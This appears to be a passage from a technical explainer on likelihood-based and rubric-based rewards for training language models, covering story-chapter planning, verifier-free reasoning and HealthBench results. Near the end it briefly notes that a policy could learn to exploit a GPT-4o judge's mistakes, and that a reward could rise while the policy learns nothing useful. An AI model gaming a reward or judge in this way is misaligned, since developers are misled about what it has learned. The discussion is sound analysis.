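Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used the same measure as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their policy plans the next chapter of a novel. It receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and ends with a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the material and the plan, and the program computes the perplexity of the real next chapter:

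improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

These thresholds are much smaller than the 41 per cent in the four-token example, because a plan does little to predict most of the words in a chapter. But the improvement compounds across tokens, so an improvement of 1 per cent makes a 2,000-token chapter about 500 million times more probable.

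This policy never sees the real chapter, so it can't earn the full reward by copying one sentence from it, as the policy in the previous example could. The model that computes the perplexity is frozen, so training can raise the reward only by changing the plan.

The data came from 30 novels published in or after 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Chapters from 22 of them, 1,004 in all, served for training, and four novels were kept for the final test. Gurung and Lapata trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO, then had the frozen model write chapters from the trained policy's plans. People who worked in creative writing compared these chapters with others. The table gives the estimated probability that they preferred the chapter from the trained planner:

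| Compared with | Overall | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Plan from the untrained policy | 64.7% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 58.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on the chapters themselves | 90.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

The second row matters most because it shows what training with the reward added. Each row is based on only 20 pairs, with one reader per pair. The overall figure of 64.7 per cent is consistent with 11 wins in 17 untied comparisons, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. The evidence for the lead over chapters written without a plan is stronger. Chapter length doesn't explain either result, since the trained planner's chapters were no longer than the others. With a 3-billion-parameter model the benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the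 untrained policy's plans on creativity and language.

Gurung and Lapata also checked the reward's underlying assumption that a plan which helps a model predict the real chapter also leads to a better new one. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with readers' choices at 0.33, which is unlikely to be chance but leaves most of the readers' preferences unexplained. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the models' chapters, so the real chapters were a reasonable target.

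### Good stories that differ from the reference

Like BLEU and ROUGE, a likelihood reward favours resemblance to the reference. If a short prompt has only one reference, the quiet story of the unopened box, a plan for the farce would earn no reward, and GRPO would steer the policy away from farce. This is less of a problem in the next-chapter task because the synopsis already fixes the main events. Reverse-Engineered Reasoning largely avoids it because each chain of reasoning is compared only with other versions written for the same text.

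Perplexity also counts every token equally, which readers do not. A plan to "use short, flat sentences" that saves 0.02 bits on each of 800 tokens saves 16 bits in total. A plan in which the father bought the car for his estranged daughter might save 3 bits on each of five tokens, or 15 bits. The two plans would get about the same reward, although the second contains the point of the story. This might be why readers who compared planned chapters with unplanned ones saw gains in creativity and language but hardly any in plot, though with so few comparisons the pattern could also be chance.

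### Questions with reference answers

For a question with a short known answer, a likelihood reward can replace the judge that decides whether the policy's answer means the same as the reference. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes its reasoning, the program inserts the reference answer in place of the policy's own, and the reward is

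P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose that after some algebra the policy would give the correct answer, 14, with probability 0.8. An exact-match checker would return 1 for 80 per cent of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, averaging 0.8, while the likelihood reward is 0.8 every time. The two rewards have the same expected value when only one form of the answer is correct, but the likelihood reward does not depend on which answer the policy samples. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are never noisier than those from the checker.

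Training also makes the reference answer itself more probable, in proportion to the reward. Some earlier methods did this at full strength regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning ended with 7 apples and the correct answer was 6, the policy would still learn to write 6, and so learn to ignore its own reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared their reward with one from a trained judge that saw the reference answer. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 areas:

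| Policy | Before training | Judge's reward | Likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, the likelihood reward beat the judge by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The differences are small, but the likelihood reward did at least as well without requiring a second model in memory. A program can mark the multiple-choice answers, so the improvement over the untrained policies doesn't depend on a judge's scores.

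A likelihood reward depends too heavily on the reference answer's wording. If the reference is 8/5, a policy whose reasoning leads it to write 1.6 gets little credit. Adding other correct forms of the answer improved results slightly in a test on mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes using a likelihood reward instead of a judge as exchanging one kind of error for another, since a judge sometimes accepts wrong answers and a likelihood reward undervalues correct paraphrases. The loss may be minor for a six-token answer, but nearly every good story will be worded differently from the reference.

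Long answers also cause a numerical problem. If each token of an 800-token story has a probability of 0.25, the probability of the whole story is about 10^−482, which an ordinary computer program rounds to zero. Every plan would then get the same reward. *RLPR* (2025) avoids this by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. For the four tokens at the start, the average rises from 0.28 without the plan to 0.44 with it. According to Yang and colleagues, the method uses this kind of difference as the reward, so a policy gets no credit for an answer that was already easy to predict. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, on general questions, this measure scored a random correct response above a random incorrect one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a judge and 61 per cent for a rule.

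Another solution is to use the logarithm of the probability as the reward, which ranks plans for a given text in the same order as perplexity. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the options on Qwen and Llama models, using both short, checkable answers and long answers that no program can check. Only log-probability rewards worked in every setting, while rewards based on the probability of the whole answer failed on long answers.

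Training succeeded on long answers, but the chains of thought stayed very short, and the process became much like ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. A developer could therefore see the reward rise while the policy learned almost nothing about planning. The next-chapter experiment rules this out by freezing the model that predicts the text, so training can improve only the plan.

### A reference made from the policy's own attempts

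All these methods need a good text for every prompt. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, build one from the policy's own output. Their reward is a rubric score rather than a likelihood, so it brings the judge back into training. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes eight attempts.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads all eight and combines them into one improved response.
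3. The frozen copy turns that response into at least five yes-or-no criteria.
4. GPT-4o checks each attempt against each criterion.
5. The reward is the share of criteria that the attempt meets, with a penalty for responses longer than 750 tokens.

The method relies on the attempts having different faults. If one health answer leaves out a question about medication and another leaves out the warning signs, the combined answer can include both. On about 1 per cent of the mathematics questions, where a program can check the result, the combined answer was correct even though all eight attempts were wrong. When the combined answer differed from the majority answer, it was correct more than 80 per cent of the time.

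The main test used 500 HealthBench conversations that Jayalath and colleagues kept out of training. They also trained policies on either the physicians' rubrics or a judge's verdict on whether each attempt was equivalent to the combined response. The standard error of each score is about 0.01.

| Policy | Before training | Verdict on equivalence | Physicians' rubrics | Self-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
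| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The self-written rubrics did better than the physicians' rubrics with one policy, equally well with another and slightly worse with the third. This is surprisingly good, because the final test used physicians' rubrics and should have favoured policies trained on them. The combined response seems to have helped too, since the trained policy scored 0.34 instead of 0.38 when the frozen Llama model wrote criteria from the question alone.

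However, GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored higher in testing. Policies trained on the physicians' rubrics had the same advantage, which makes the comparison between the two kinds of rubric more trustworthy than the improvement over the untrained policies. No physicians read the trained policies' answers.

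Learning this way also has a limit, because a policy's attempts become more alike as training continues, and the combined response is soon hardly better than any one of them. On HealthBench, however, all three policies eventually outscored the combined responses from their untrained versions.

Jayalath and colleagues mention creative writing as a field without a checker, but they did not test it. Combining eight garage stories would be much harder than combining eight health answers. Good advice from different answers can usually be combined, but a fight over a lawnmower in a farce may ruin the silence around an unopened box in another story. The prompt for health answers tells the model to find common themes and reconcile differences. A rubric built from stories combined this way would reward the policy for whatever its stories already had in common.
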